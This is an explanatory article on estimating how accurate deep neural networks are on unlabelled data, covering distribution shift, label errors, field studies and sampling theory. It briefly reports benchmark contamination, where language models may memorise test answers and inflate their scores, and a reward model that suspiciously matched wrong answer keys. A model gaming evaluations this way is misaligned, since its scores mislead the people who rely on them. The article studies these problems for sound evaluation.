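# Estimating the accuracy of a deep neural network on unlabelled test data

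## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights, arranged in layers, which its developers fit to examples. Most research on testing such networks concerns classifiers, which take an input, such as a photograph or a film review, and pick one answer from a fixed list. Developers check a classifier on a test set, a collection of inputs held back from training. Each input has a label, the answer that people have judged correct. The classifier's accuracy is the share of inputs for which its answer matches the label.

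After release, the network receives inputs that nobody has labelled, and these may differ from the test set in ways the developers did not foresee. Estimating accuracy on unlabelled data means working out how often the network is right on those inputs, using few or no new labels.

### What an accuracy figure measures

Suppose a network M is tested on n inputs with their labels, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ). Its test accuracy is the fraction of these inputs for which M(xᵢ) = yᵢ. This figure is exact for those n inputs, but people usually want the accuracy over all the inputs the network will be given, and they use the test accuracy to estimate it.

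The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the two quantities separate names in *New Report* (2026), which introduces a guide to evaluation statistics. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed questions in a test, and "generalized accuracy" is performance over the wider population of similar questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions for language models, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the selection of test questions adds uncertainty to estimates of generalized accuracy.

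That uncertainty shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A network that answers 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn inputs correctly has a measured accuracy of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 88% to 92%. The interval accounts for random sampling error but not for sampling from the wrong population, which is often the bigger worry for a network in daily use.

The source is the distribution of inputs and labels on which developers trained and validated the model, and the target is the distribution on which they want to know its accuracy. An operational set is a collection of inputs, usually unlabelled, from the setting where the model runs or will run. Estimation error is the absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points.

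### When a test score deserves trust

A test score is a fair guide to accuracy on the target inputs if the test inputs resemble them, include enough examples of the cases that matter, and are correctly labelled. Each condition can fail even when the other two hold.

Unlabelled data can easily differ from the data on which a network's accuracy was measured. In *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives and Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.57% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 78.90% on a set in which half the texts were customer reviews from another collection. If the original figure still held for the film reviews, the network was right on only about 70% of the customer reviews.

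A test set can also match the target in its overall mix and still hold too few of the inputs that matter. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 phone apps in a test set are malware. A detector that labels every app harmless is 99% accurate. A better detector that catches 8 of the 10 has a measured detection rate of 80%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. *Test Optimization in DNN Testing* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 90 papers, describes the same problem in an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, where estimates of accuracy for separate classes had high errors, especially when the subset was small. Test adequacy is the degree to which a test set can support the conclusion drawn from it. Some researchers try to quantify it with coverage measures, which count how much of a network's internal behaviour the test inputs exercise.

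The best-documented case of faulty test labels is ImageNet, the photograph collection researchers most often use to compare image classifiers. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled its validation images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Roughly another third of the images contain objects from several classes, though the original scheme allows only one answer per image. With the new labels, measured accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for conventionally trained classifiers and by 5–6% for multimodal language models. Part of that rise comes from a more lenient rule that counts any valid label as correct, but the unequal effect matters when comparing the two kinds of model. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) put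 the average error rate across ten test sets at 3.3% or more.

The EU's AI Act has a similar list. It requires test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, with suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used (European Commission, *Article 10*). According to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, the high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

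### Why labels are scarce when inputs are not

In ordinary use, a camera on a car, an app store or a complaints inbox produces thousands of inputs a day at almost no cost. But a person, often an expert, has to examine each input to label it. Hu and colleagues note that labelling takes time, money and specialist knowledge, and that testing may have to continue as new data arrive each day.

The ImageNet work shows how much labour it can take to decide which label is correct. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators, who studied each class before labelling it. The annotators' questions kept exposing cases that the guidelines did not settle, so the team revised the guidelines midway and began a second pass over images it had already done. To confirm the species of one snake, the team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The team also could not leave the labelling to a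 machine. On a set of difficult images where the language model GPT-4o disagreed with the annotators, they accepted or incorporated its answer about half the time and kept their own otherwise.

Even careful relabelling efforts can disagree. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) compared this relabelling with an earlier one and found that, for 86% of images, the two agreed on whether the original label was right.

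A tester works with a labelling budget, the number of inputs that can receive correct labels. Zhang and colleagues used budgets of 50 to 200 labels for operational sets of 5,614 to 25,000 inputs.

### Confidence and calibration

An unlabelled input does come with one free piece of information, the network's own output. The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns those scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

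pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, the softmax output is about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts "cat", and its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is about 0.67.

The formula does not guarantee that such answers are right 67% of the time. A network is calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct. Calibration is valuable because a calibrated network's average confidence equals its accuracy. For example, if a calibrated network answers 100 inputs with confidence 0.9 and 100 with confidence 0.6, it gets about 90 and 60 of them right, so its accuracy is about 75%, which is also its average confidence. That average is a label-free estimate of accuracy, meaning one that uses no labels from the target.

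Calibration depends on both the network and the data distribution. A digit classifier that is well calibrated on clean scans might have 95% confidence on smudged ones but classify only 70% of them correctly, and we would need labels to find this out.

A network can also be perfectly calibrated without its confidence separating right answers from wrong ones. For example, a network that reports 0.8 on every input and is right on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong. To find likely errors, testers use a selection score, a number computed for each unlabelled input to decide which inputs to label. One popular score, DeepGini, is 1 − Σpₖ². It is about 0.49 for the cat above and approaches zero as the network puts all its probability on a single class. Labelling the highest-scoring inputs first is a form of prioritisation, an ordering meant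 to put likely errors first.

### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is any difference between source and target. Its standard classification comes from the two ways of splitting the joint probability of an input x and a label y:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays fixed. For example, a plant-identification app might be trained on photographs from sunny afternoons, but people use it at dusk. The pictures are darker, but the correct label for a picture of an oak is still "oak". Accuracy may fall anyway, because the training data included few dark pictures.

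In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, a clinic sees more influenza in January than in June, but patients with influenza show the same symptoms in both months. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) uses this definition and estimates the new class frequencies. A change in these frequencies can change overall accuracy even when accuracy on each class stays the same. A mail filter that is right on 99% of ordinary messages and 80% of spam is 97.1% accurate when a tenth of the mail is spam and 89.5% accurate when half of it is.

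The remaining possibility is a change in the labelling rule, P(y|x). Suppose the staff of an email provider decide in March that marketing newsletters now count as spam. The messages and the filter's outputs look the same as they did in February, but the filter is now wrong on every newsletter it used to get right. No calculation on the unlabelled mail can detect this drop in accuracy, because nothing in that mail has changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), researchers who estimate accuracy without labels commonly assume that P(y|x) is the same in source and target, and look only for changes in the inputs.

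Real shifts seldom fit neatly into these types. Hu and colleagues instead classify shifts by origin. Synthetic shift comes from computer-made damage, such as artificial fog on a photograph. Natural shift comes from data collected elsewhere, such as wildlife pictures from a different group of camera traps. Synthetic shift is much easier to produce, and more studies use it. In a sample of 26 papers on choosing test inputs, Zhang and colleagues found that 23 used original test data, 8 used artificial corruption, 2 used natural shift and none used label shift. For performance estimation, Hu and colleagues found that 32% of studies had tested their methods only on data from the source distribution, where estimation is easiest.

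### Four tasks under many names

How a tester should use a labelling budget depends on the goal. Hu and colleagues sorted the literature up to July 2023 into four tasks and collected the names that two research communities had given them. The table lists some of these names.

| Task | Goal | Names in software engineering | Names in machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault detection | Find as many wrong answers as possible | Test selection, test prioritisation, bug detection | Misclassification detection, failure prediction |
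| Performance estimation | Estimate accuracy on the whole operational set | Accuracy estimation, efficient testing | Performance prediction, AutoEval, label-efficient model evaluation |
| Model selection | Find the best of several candidate models | Comparative testing, model selection | Model ranking |
| Retraining | Find the inputs that most improve the model after further training | Model repair, model enhancement | Model retraining |

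Performance estimation and model selection can do without new labels altogether.

Software engineers and machine-learning researchers differ in their aims and methods as well as their vocabulary. Software engineers have long chosen which tests to run on ordinary programs, and many of them brought this practice to neural networks. Half of their work in the survey concerned fault detection, and 41 of their 43 papers used methods that need some labels. Among machine-learning researchers, performance estimation was the most common task, at 55%, and 20 of 32 papers used no labels. The two groups rarely compared their methods with each other's. Only two of the machine-learning papers included a software-engineering method as a baseline, so a claim to beat existing methods may cover only the methods from one field.

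Hu and colleagues use "fault" for any input on which the network is wrong, while Zhang and colleagues reserve it for a shared cause of several wrong answers. The second sense is more useful, because a hundred errors on blurred sevens may need only one repair. A single wrong answer is then called a misprediction. Some experimental evidence supports this narrower sense. Zhang and colleagues grouped mispredictions by similarity and retrained networks on part of one group. For handwritten digits, accuracy improved by 67% on average on the rest of that group and by 21% on the other groups.

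### Finding errors and measuring accuracy pull apart

Fault detection and performance estimation both start with an operational set and a limited labelling budget, such as 100 labels. Formally, fault detection seeks the subset on which the network's accuracy is lowest, while performance estimation seeks a subset on which accuracy is as close as possible to accuracy on the whole set. Suppose the network gets 9,500 of 10,000 inputs right. An ideal fault detector would return 100 mispredictions, so accuracy on that sample would be 0%, 95 points below the true accuracy. A random sample of 100 would contain about five mispredictions, which makes it inefficient for finding errors, but its accuracy would usually be within four or five points of the true accuracy.

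Real selection scores behave much the same way. In the classification experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the best score for finding errors was distance-based surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's internal representation. With budgets that averaged 125 labels, it found 105 mispredictions on average, but the uncorrected accuracy on the inputs it chose differed from the true accuracy by 73 points. DeepGini found 59 mispredictions, with an error of 36 points. Random sampling had an error of 1.97 points, the lowest of the fifteen methods. Statisticians can correct for an unrepresentative sample if they know each input's chance of selection, but a tester who takes the highest-scoring inputs has no such probabilities.

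An error-rich sample also contains a disproportionate share of wrong labels, because a network counts as wrong whenever it disagrees with the label, even if the label is the mistake. Guo found that wrong labels made up 11.1% of the whole ImageNet validation set, 28% of the images that the standard classifier ResNet-50 got wrong, and 61% of those that every one of 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels got wrong. These figures imply that a wrongly labelled image was about twelve times as likely as a correctly labelled one to be in that last group. Only 11% of the images in the group were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the failures a tester would hope to find. Operational data that experts label afresh should have less of this problem, though inputs that are hard for a network are often hard for the experts too.

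## Field evidence that good test scores can mislead

Many researchers have remeasured the accuracy of networks with good test scores on newly collected and labelled inputs, and often found it lower. The old and new data usually differ in several ways at once, so these studies show the size of the drop more clearly than its cause.

### Rebuilding two well-known test sets

The mildest change of data is a new test set made the same way as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, made one for ImageNet and one for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of photographs in ten classes. They took new images from the original sources and gave the people checking them the original instructions. They ran dozens of published classifiers on both the old and new images.

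Every classifier was less accurate on the new images. The best accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 82.9% to 72.2% on ImageNet. The new ImageNet set had 10,000 images, enough to keep sampling error to about one point. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), an earlier round of the CIFAR-10 work, had found drops of 4 to 10 points.

One suspect was reuse. Researchers had compared models on the same test images for almost ten years, and anyone who tries a hundred settings and keeps the best scorer is partly selecting for luck on those images. Recht and colleagues split the gap into three parts. Let L be the error rate, S the old test set, D the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ their new counterparts:

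L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

The first bracket is the effect of reuse, the second is the difference between the two distributions, and the third is sampling error. A single model's scores cannot separate the first two brackets, but the scores of many models can help. If reuse were to blame, the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. In fact they gained more. The fitted lines, in percentages, were:

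- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Each point gained on the old CIFAR-10 test set came with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. This is good evidence against overfitting that grows with tuning. It does not rule out an equal penalty for every model from reusing the test set, because that would not change the slopes.

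The more likely cause is a difference in the images. ImageNet's creators had asked online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues repeated this step, recorded the share of workers who picked each photograph, and built three versions of the new test set from the same pool. Average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original set when they used the photographs that workers picked most often, and 3.2 points lower when they chose at random among photographs that at least 70% of workers had picked. It was 11.8 points lower when they chose photographs whose shares matched those in the original set. Changing this one detail of the selection procedure moved accuracy by about 14 points, even though the team had checked the labels by hand in all three versions. The matching may have been imperfect, since many of the shares came from only about ten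 workers.

### Pneumonia detection across hospitals

Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment and record-keeping, so moving a neural network between them is a larger change. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai, then tested it first on other patients from those two sources and then on the Indiana patients.

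The main measure was AUC, the probability that a random X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.931 on the first two hospitals and 0.815 in Indiana. With the cut-off set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, the network wrongly flagged 29% of the pneumonia-free X-rays from the first two hospitals and 77% of those from Indiana.

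The likely cause is that the network used the hospital as a clue. About 34% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of those from the NIH. Ranking X-rays only by hospital gave an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. Zech and colleagues also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two hospitals. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right.

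To test this explanation, the team resampled the training data to vary only the pneumonia rates at Mount Sinai and the NIH. With a rate of 5% at both, AUC was 0.739 on those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, AUC rose to 0.899 on those two but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. This controlled comparison is much stronger causal evidence than the original gap.

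The pooled test score was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the data. The network that scored 0.931 on both together scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays and 0.733 on the NIH's, because the clue is useless within one hospital. Its confidence would also have been a poor guide. In a well-calibrated network, a plot of actual against predicted pneumonia rates has a slope of 1. Zech and colleagues found slopes from 0.047 to 10.4 across the pairs of training and test hospitals.

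Two weaknesses limit the study. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its 0.815 is wide, from 0.745 to 0.885. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays also counted possible pneumonia more liberally than the other two sources did, so some of the difference in rates comes from how the X-rays were labelled.

### External validation of recent medical models

External validation means testing a model on data from institutions that supplied none of its training data. *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery* (2026) did this for a network trained to detect skin cancer in microscope slides. In Mohs surgery, the surgeon removes tissue in layers and checks each one for remaining cancer. The network's accuracy was 96.5% on 228 slides from its own institution, 90.0% on 80 slides from Helsinki and 92.4% on 316 slides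 from Radboud, in the Netherlands.

The four-point fall at Radboud came with a large change in the kind of error the network made. The published rates imply that it missed 1 of 114 cancerous slides at its own institution and 22 of 114 at Radboud, while its false-alarm rate fell from 6% to 1%. That pattern would fit a cut-off that was too high for Radboud's slides, perhaps because of differences in staining or scanning. The developers had not adjusted the cut-off on either external set.

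*Finding Holes* (2026) tested a network that detects cribriform growth, a pattern of sieve-like holes in prostate tumours. On outside data, its AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.90 and its false-alarm rate rose from 7% to 30%, though the share of cases it detected fell only from 92% to 90%.

As in the malware example, high overall accuracy can hide poor detection of rare cases. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (2026) followed a commercial tool that looks for unexpected blood clots in the lungs. The tool was 99.6% accurate on 4,344 scans but found only 21 of the 32 clots. It did not analyse another 1,179 scans, including three with clots, because the hospital had not set up those types of scan to reach it.

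### Why one gap does not predict the next

All these gaps were found only after someone had labelled data from the new setting. Researchers also choose which settings to test, often based on what labelled data they can get, so the published gaps are not a random sample of the gaps users will meet. The gaps vary widely even within one disease. The table gives examples from *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a review of models that diagnose Parkinson's disease.

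| Input to the model | Measure | Original data | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | Accuracy | 96.4% | 98.2% |
| Brain-wave recordings | Accuracy | 92.5% | 90.2% |
| Handwriting and movement | Balanced accuracy | about 82% | about 38–65% |
| Speech | AUC | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Molecular markers | AUC | 0.83 | 0.72 |

The speech model's score fell by 0.20 even though it started at 0.98, so a high original score does not rule out a large drop. In other fields too, some models score about as well on external data as on internal data, and others do not. In *Automated interpretation of cardiotocography using deep learning in a nationwide multicenter study* (2025), a network that reads fetal heart-rate traces had an AUC of 0.880 on its internal test and between 0.862 and 0.895 on three external ones. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (2026) reviews a model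 for detecting tears in the aorta whose score dropped from 0.86 to 0.67 at another hospital and recovered only to 0.74 after further training on local data.

Averages over many studies do not isolate the effect of new data on accuracy, because they compare different models. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (2026) found that commercial tools caught 77% of fractures and non-commercial ones 88%. The studies tested all the commercial tools on external data, but used a mixture of internal and external data for the non-commercial ones. The 11-point difference therefore combines the effect of new data with differences between the tools.

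The straight lines from the rebuilt test sets predict a model's new accuracy from its old one quite well. But Recht and colleagues could draw each line only after labelling the new images, and the line for CIFAR-10 would give badly wrong predictions for ImageNet.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Some of this unpredictability comes from random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights, which developers control with a number called the seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the seed. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the ordinary ImageNet test, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points.

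The team then gave the copies stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated photographs, mean accuracy was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times that of the ordinary test scores. Two copies with the same ordinary score could easily differ by five points on these photographs. Ordinary scores were little help in predicting which copies would do better on the stress tests, since the confidence intervals for the correlations between the two all included zero.

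D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many networks that do equally well on the source but may behave differently elsewhere. The training data do not favour one of these networks over another, so the random seed can determine which one the procedure returns. The pneumonia case had a different cause. Using the hospital as a clue improved scores on the training data, so any network trained to score well on them would tend to learn to do so.

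The evidence is strongest for severe artificial damage. The effect was smaller on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. The standard deviation of accuracy there was only 0.2 points, about twice that on ordinary photographs of the same classes. Although the copies had similar overall accuracy, two copies gave different answers on 51% of the ObjectNet photographs on average, compared with about 25% of the ordinary ones.

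The same thing happened with a network for detecting eye disease, built for real use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. AUC varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar cameras but clearly differed on the new one. A team that retrains a network with the same data and code therefore cannot assume that an accuracy figure measured on the target data before retraining still applies. In a similar test of a skin-disease network, most of the variation across skin types could have been sampling noise.

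### Wrong answers in the answer key

A test set with suitable inputs can still mislead if its labels are wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports an average label error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets it examined. A program first used a classifier's probabilities to flag examples whose given label looked unlikely. Five online workers then reviewed each flagged example, except in the two largest collections, where only a random sample of the flagged examples was reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

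The workers confirmed label errors in 51% of the flagged examples on average. Error rates ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick sketches. These are minimum figures, because nobody checked the unflagged examples. The rate for ImageNet was 5.8%, about half of what Volkov and colleagues found when they relabelled the whole validation set.

Correcting the label errors did not change the ranking of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. On the mislabelled images, however, larger models predicted the wrong label more often than smaller models did, and the corrected label less often. This may be because the same labelling mistakes occur in the training data and larger models learn them better. If the share of mislabelled ImageNet images rose by 6%, the smaller ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrected labels. A company is therefore more likely to choose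 the wrong model when it tests on its own noisy data than when it tests on a well-kept public benchmark.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks for language models, using the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it estimates the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions together. In the version they used, the probability that model m matches the answer key on question i is:

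P = cᵢ + (dᵢ − cᵢ) · σ(aᵢ(θₘ − bᵢ))

Here θₘ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so the probability of a match is near cᵢ for very weak models and near dᵢ for very strong ones.

Stronger models match the answer key more often on a sound question, so if they match it less often, the key is probably wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with dᵢ fixed at 1 and once with dᵢ fixed at 0, and flagged it if the second fit was better. This flagged 874 of 19,164 questions. Of these, 81% had a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. For example, one key marked as correct an answer stating that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

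Many of the errors came from automatic labelling rules, and others were copied from older benchmarks along with the questions. The precision figures need some caution because the language model GPT-5.4 made the final decision on each answer key, combining the verdicts of several strong models. Both the flagging and the check could miss a mistake that strong models share.

### Test questions seen in training

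The audit also found a reward model that agreed with wrong keys suspiciously often. Reward models score other models' answers to provide a training signal for them. This one matched the wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel say its training data may have included benchmark questions, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to these benchmarks, but the model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which.

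Contamination occurs when test questions appear in a model's training data. It is a more direct problem than the reuse of ImageNet, where developers mainly used the scores to choose between models. A contaminated model may have memorised the answers, in which case its test score is a poor guide to its accuracy on new questions.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, tried to measure the effect with tests used only once. The idea comes from the one-time pad, a cipher that uses each key for a single message. Every six months, a program builds a private test from newly posted research papers. Models have to put shuffled sentences in order, fill in missing sentences, or pick the passage that comes next. After the evaluation, the team publishes the test and retires it.

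They compare a model's score p on a public benchmark with its score q on a private test in the same field:

2(p − q) / (p + q)

A model that scores 80% on the public benchmark and 40% on the private test gets 0.67, and a model with equal scores gets 0. The full measure averages this value over several pairs of tests and adds a similar term for unpaired tests.

The private tests give stable results. When the team generated one of them 32 times from the same papers, the standard deviation of a small Llama model's accuracy stayed below one point. Model rankings on the private tests also correlated at 0.61 to 0.76 with those on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. However, ordering shuffled sentences is a different task from solving a mathematics problem, so a gap between the two scores may reflect the difference in tasks as well as contamination. It is safer to use the gap to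 compare models on the same pair of tests than to estimate how much contamination raised one model's score.

### Right once and right every time

Even with sound questions and labels, a single accuracy figure may measure the wrong thing. Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. For one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them.

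The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Each family grew from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong in four tries, so the scores would probably be higher on a random sample of easy questions.

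Some of the drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). Average accuracy is the right quantity to estimate for a company that sorts a million photographs and can tolerate some mistakes, but consistency matters more for an automated job that fails if any one of its steps fails. Two models that are each right 97% of the time can differ greatly in consistency if one always fails on the same few questions and the other fails occasionally on many.

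## What sampling theory guarantees when some inputs are labelled

The field studies tested networks on new data that had labels. A tester who can label only 200 inputs has to estimate the accuracy on thousands of others from those 200. Sampling theory, the branch of statistics behind opinion polls, shows how to do this. Its guarantees come from choosing the inputs to label at random, so they hold even for a network that is badly calibrated or fails on unexpected inputs.

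### The margin of error of a random sample

In simple random sampling, every input in the operational set has the same chance of selection. Let p be the network's true accuracy on the set, and give each labelled input a score of 1 if the network is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each score has mean p and variance p(1 − p). The average of n such scores, written p̂, also has mean p, so it is an unbiased estimate: over many repeated samples, it comes out neither too high nor too low on average. Its variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

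SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The size of the operational set hardly affects the standard error. Drawing 200 inputs from 10,000 without repeats makes the standard error only 1% smaller than this formula gives.

Suppose the network gets 188 of 200 inputs right. The estimate p̂ is 94%, and using it in place of p gives a standard error of 1.7 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, p̂ ± 1.96 SE, runs from 90.7% to 97.3%.

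This textbook interval works badly for very accurate networks. If all 200 answers are right, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) found in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that even with much larger samples, adding one label can sharply reduce how often the interval contains the true value. When the true error rate is 0.5%, the nominal 95% interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 labels but only 79.2% of the time with 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 labels, the interval for a sample with exactly one error ends just below 0.5%, and about 15% of samples have exactly one error.

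The Wilson interval avoids most of this trouble. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of p̂, with the standard error computed from that p and not from p̂. Solving for the end points, with z = 1.96, gives:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For 188 correct answers out of 200, the 95% Wilson interval is 89.8% to 96.5%. It extends further below the observed 94% than above it because lower accuracies have larger standard errors. For 200 out of 200, the interval is 98.1% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared several intervals on simulated tests of language models. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests.

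### When the sample contains no errors

A sample with no errors still allows some errors in the rest of the set. If the true error rate is r, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. After 300 tests without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects and complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations with no deaths.

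The rule requires many labelled inputs to show that errors are rare. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a study of automatic document reading, calculates that bounding the error rate at 1 in 1,000 takes about 2,995 error-free checks of critical items such as payment amounts. A single error in the sample would raise the requirement to about 4,740. A system that meets this bound and reads a million amounts a day could still get a thousand of them wrong.

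Many safety tests are too small for such a bound. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests that try to provoke harmful answers from language models. If a model gives a harmful answer to 1 prompt in 1,000, the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT test have a 73% chance of producing none. The largest test in the review had 2,100 prompts, so a result with no harmful answers would bound the rate at 0.14%.

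The bound for a subgroup depends only on the tests in that subgroup. If the network made no errors on the 300 tests, and 30 of them were night-time photographs, its error rate on such photographs could still be almost 10%.

### Labelling some groups more heavily

With random sampling, most of the inputs a tester labels are ones the network gets right. The tester can often do better by dividing the operational set into groups, or strata, and choosing how many inputs to label from each.

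For example, suppose an operational set contains 10,000 inputs, and the network is uncertain about 1,000 of them and confident about the other 9,000. If it is wrong on 40% of the uncertain inputs and 1% of the confident ones, it makes 400 + 90 = 490 errors, so its true accuracy is 95.1%. The tester knows the size of each group but not the error rates.

Suppose the tester labels 100 random inputs from each group and finds the expected 40 errors among the uncertain ones and 1 among the confident ones. Plain accuracy on the sample is 159/200, or 79.5%, because half the sample comes from a group that makes up a tenth of the set. The stratified estimate weights each group's accuracy by its share of the operational set:

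0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 99% = 95.1%

The standard error of this estimate is also smaller than that of a random sample. Each group contributes the square of its share times the variance of its own average:

SE = √(0.1² × 0.4 × 0.6/100 + 0.9² × 0.01 × 0.99/100) ≈ 1.0 point

Labelling 200 inputs chosen at random from the whole set gives an accuracy estimate with a standard error of 1.5 points. Matching the precision of the stratified design would take about 450 randomly chosen inputs.

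Neyman allocation divides a fixed number of labels between the groups to minimise the standard error. If group h has Nₕ inputs and its right-or-wrong scores have standard deviation σₕ, it gets labels in proportion to Nₕσₕ. In the example, σ is √(0.4 × 0.6) ≈ 0.49 for the uncertain group and √(0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 0.10 for the confident one. The products are about 490 and 895, so the 200 labels split into about 71 and 129. The larger group gets more labels even though it has far fewer errors, because a small mistake in estimating its error rate affects 9,000 inputs.

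| Uncertain inputs labelled | Confident inputs labelled | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| about 20, by chance | about 180, by chance | 1.53 |
| 20 | 180 | 1.28 |
| 71 | 129 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.02 |
| 180 | 20 | 2.04 |

An equal split is almost as good as the best split in this example, so the tester does not need precise values of σ. But putting 180 labels into the uncertain group, as someone looking for errors might do, is worse than random sampling.

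The tester doesn't know σ before labelling, so they have to guess it from a small pilot sample or from a selection score. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024), a study of sampling methods for neural networks, used the spread of the selection scores within each group. This can mislead, because if every input in a group has confidence 0.6, the scores have no spread even though the network may be wrong on 40% of the inputs.

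The standard error reported at the end is also an estimate. In the example with 100 labels per group, there is a 37% chance of finding no errors among the confident inputs. The formula would then treat that group's accuracy as exactly 100%. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be nearly 3%, which would lower overall accuracy by 2.7 points.

### Weights for unequal chances

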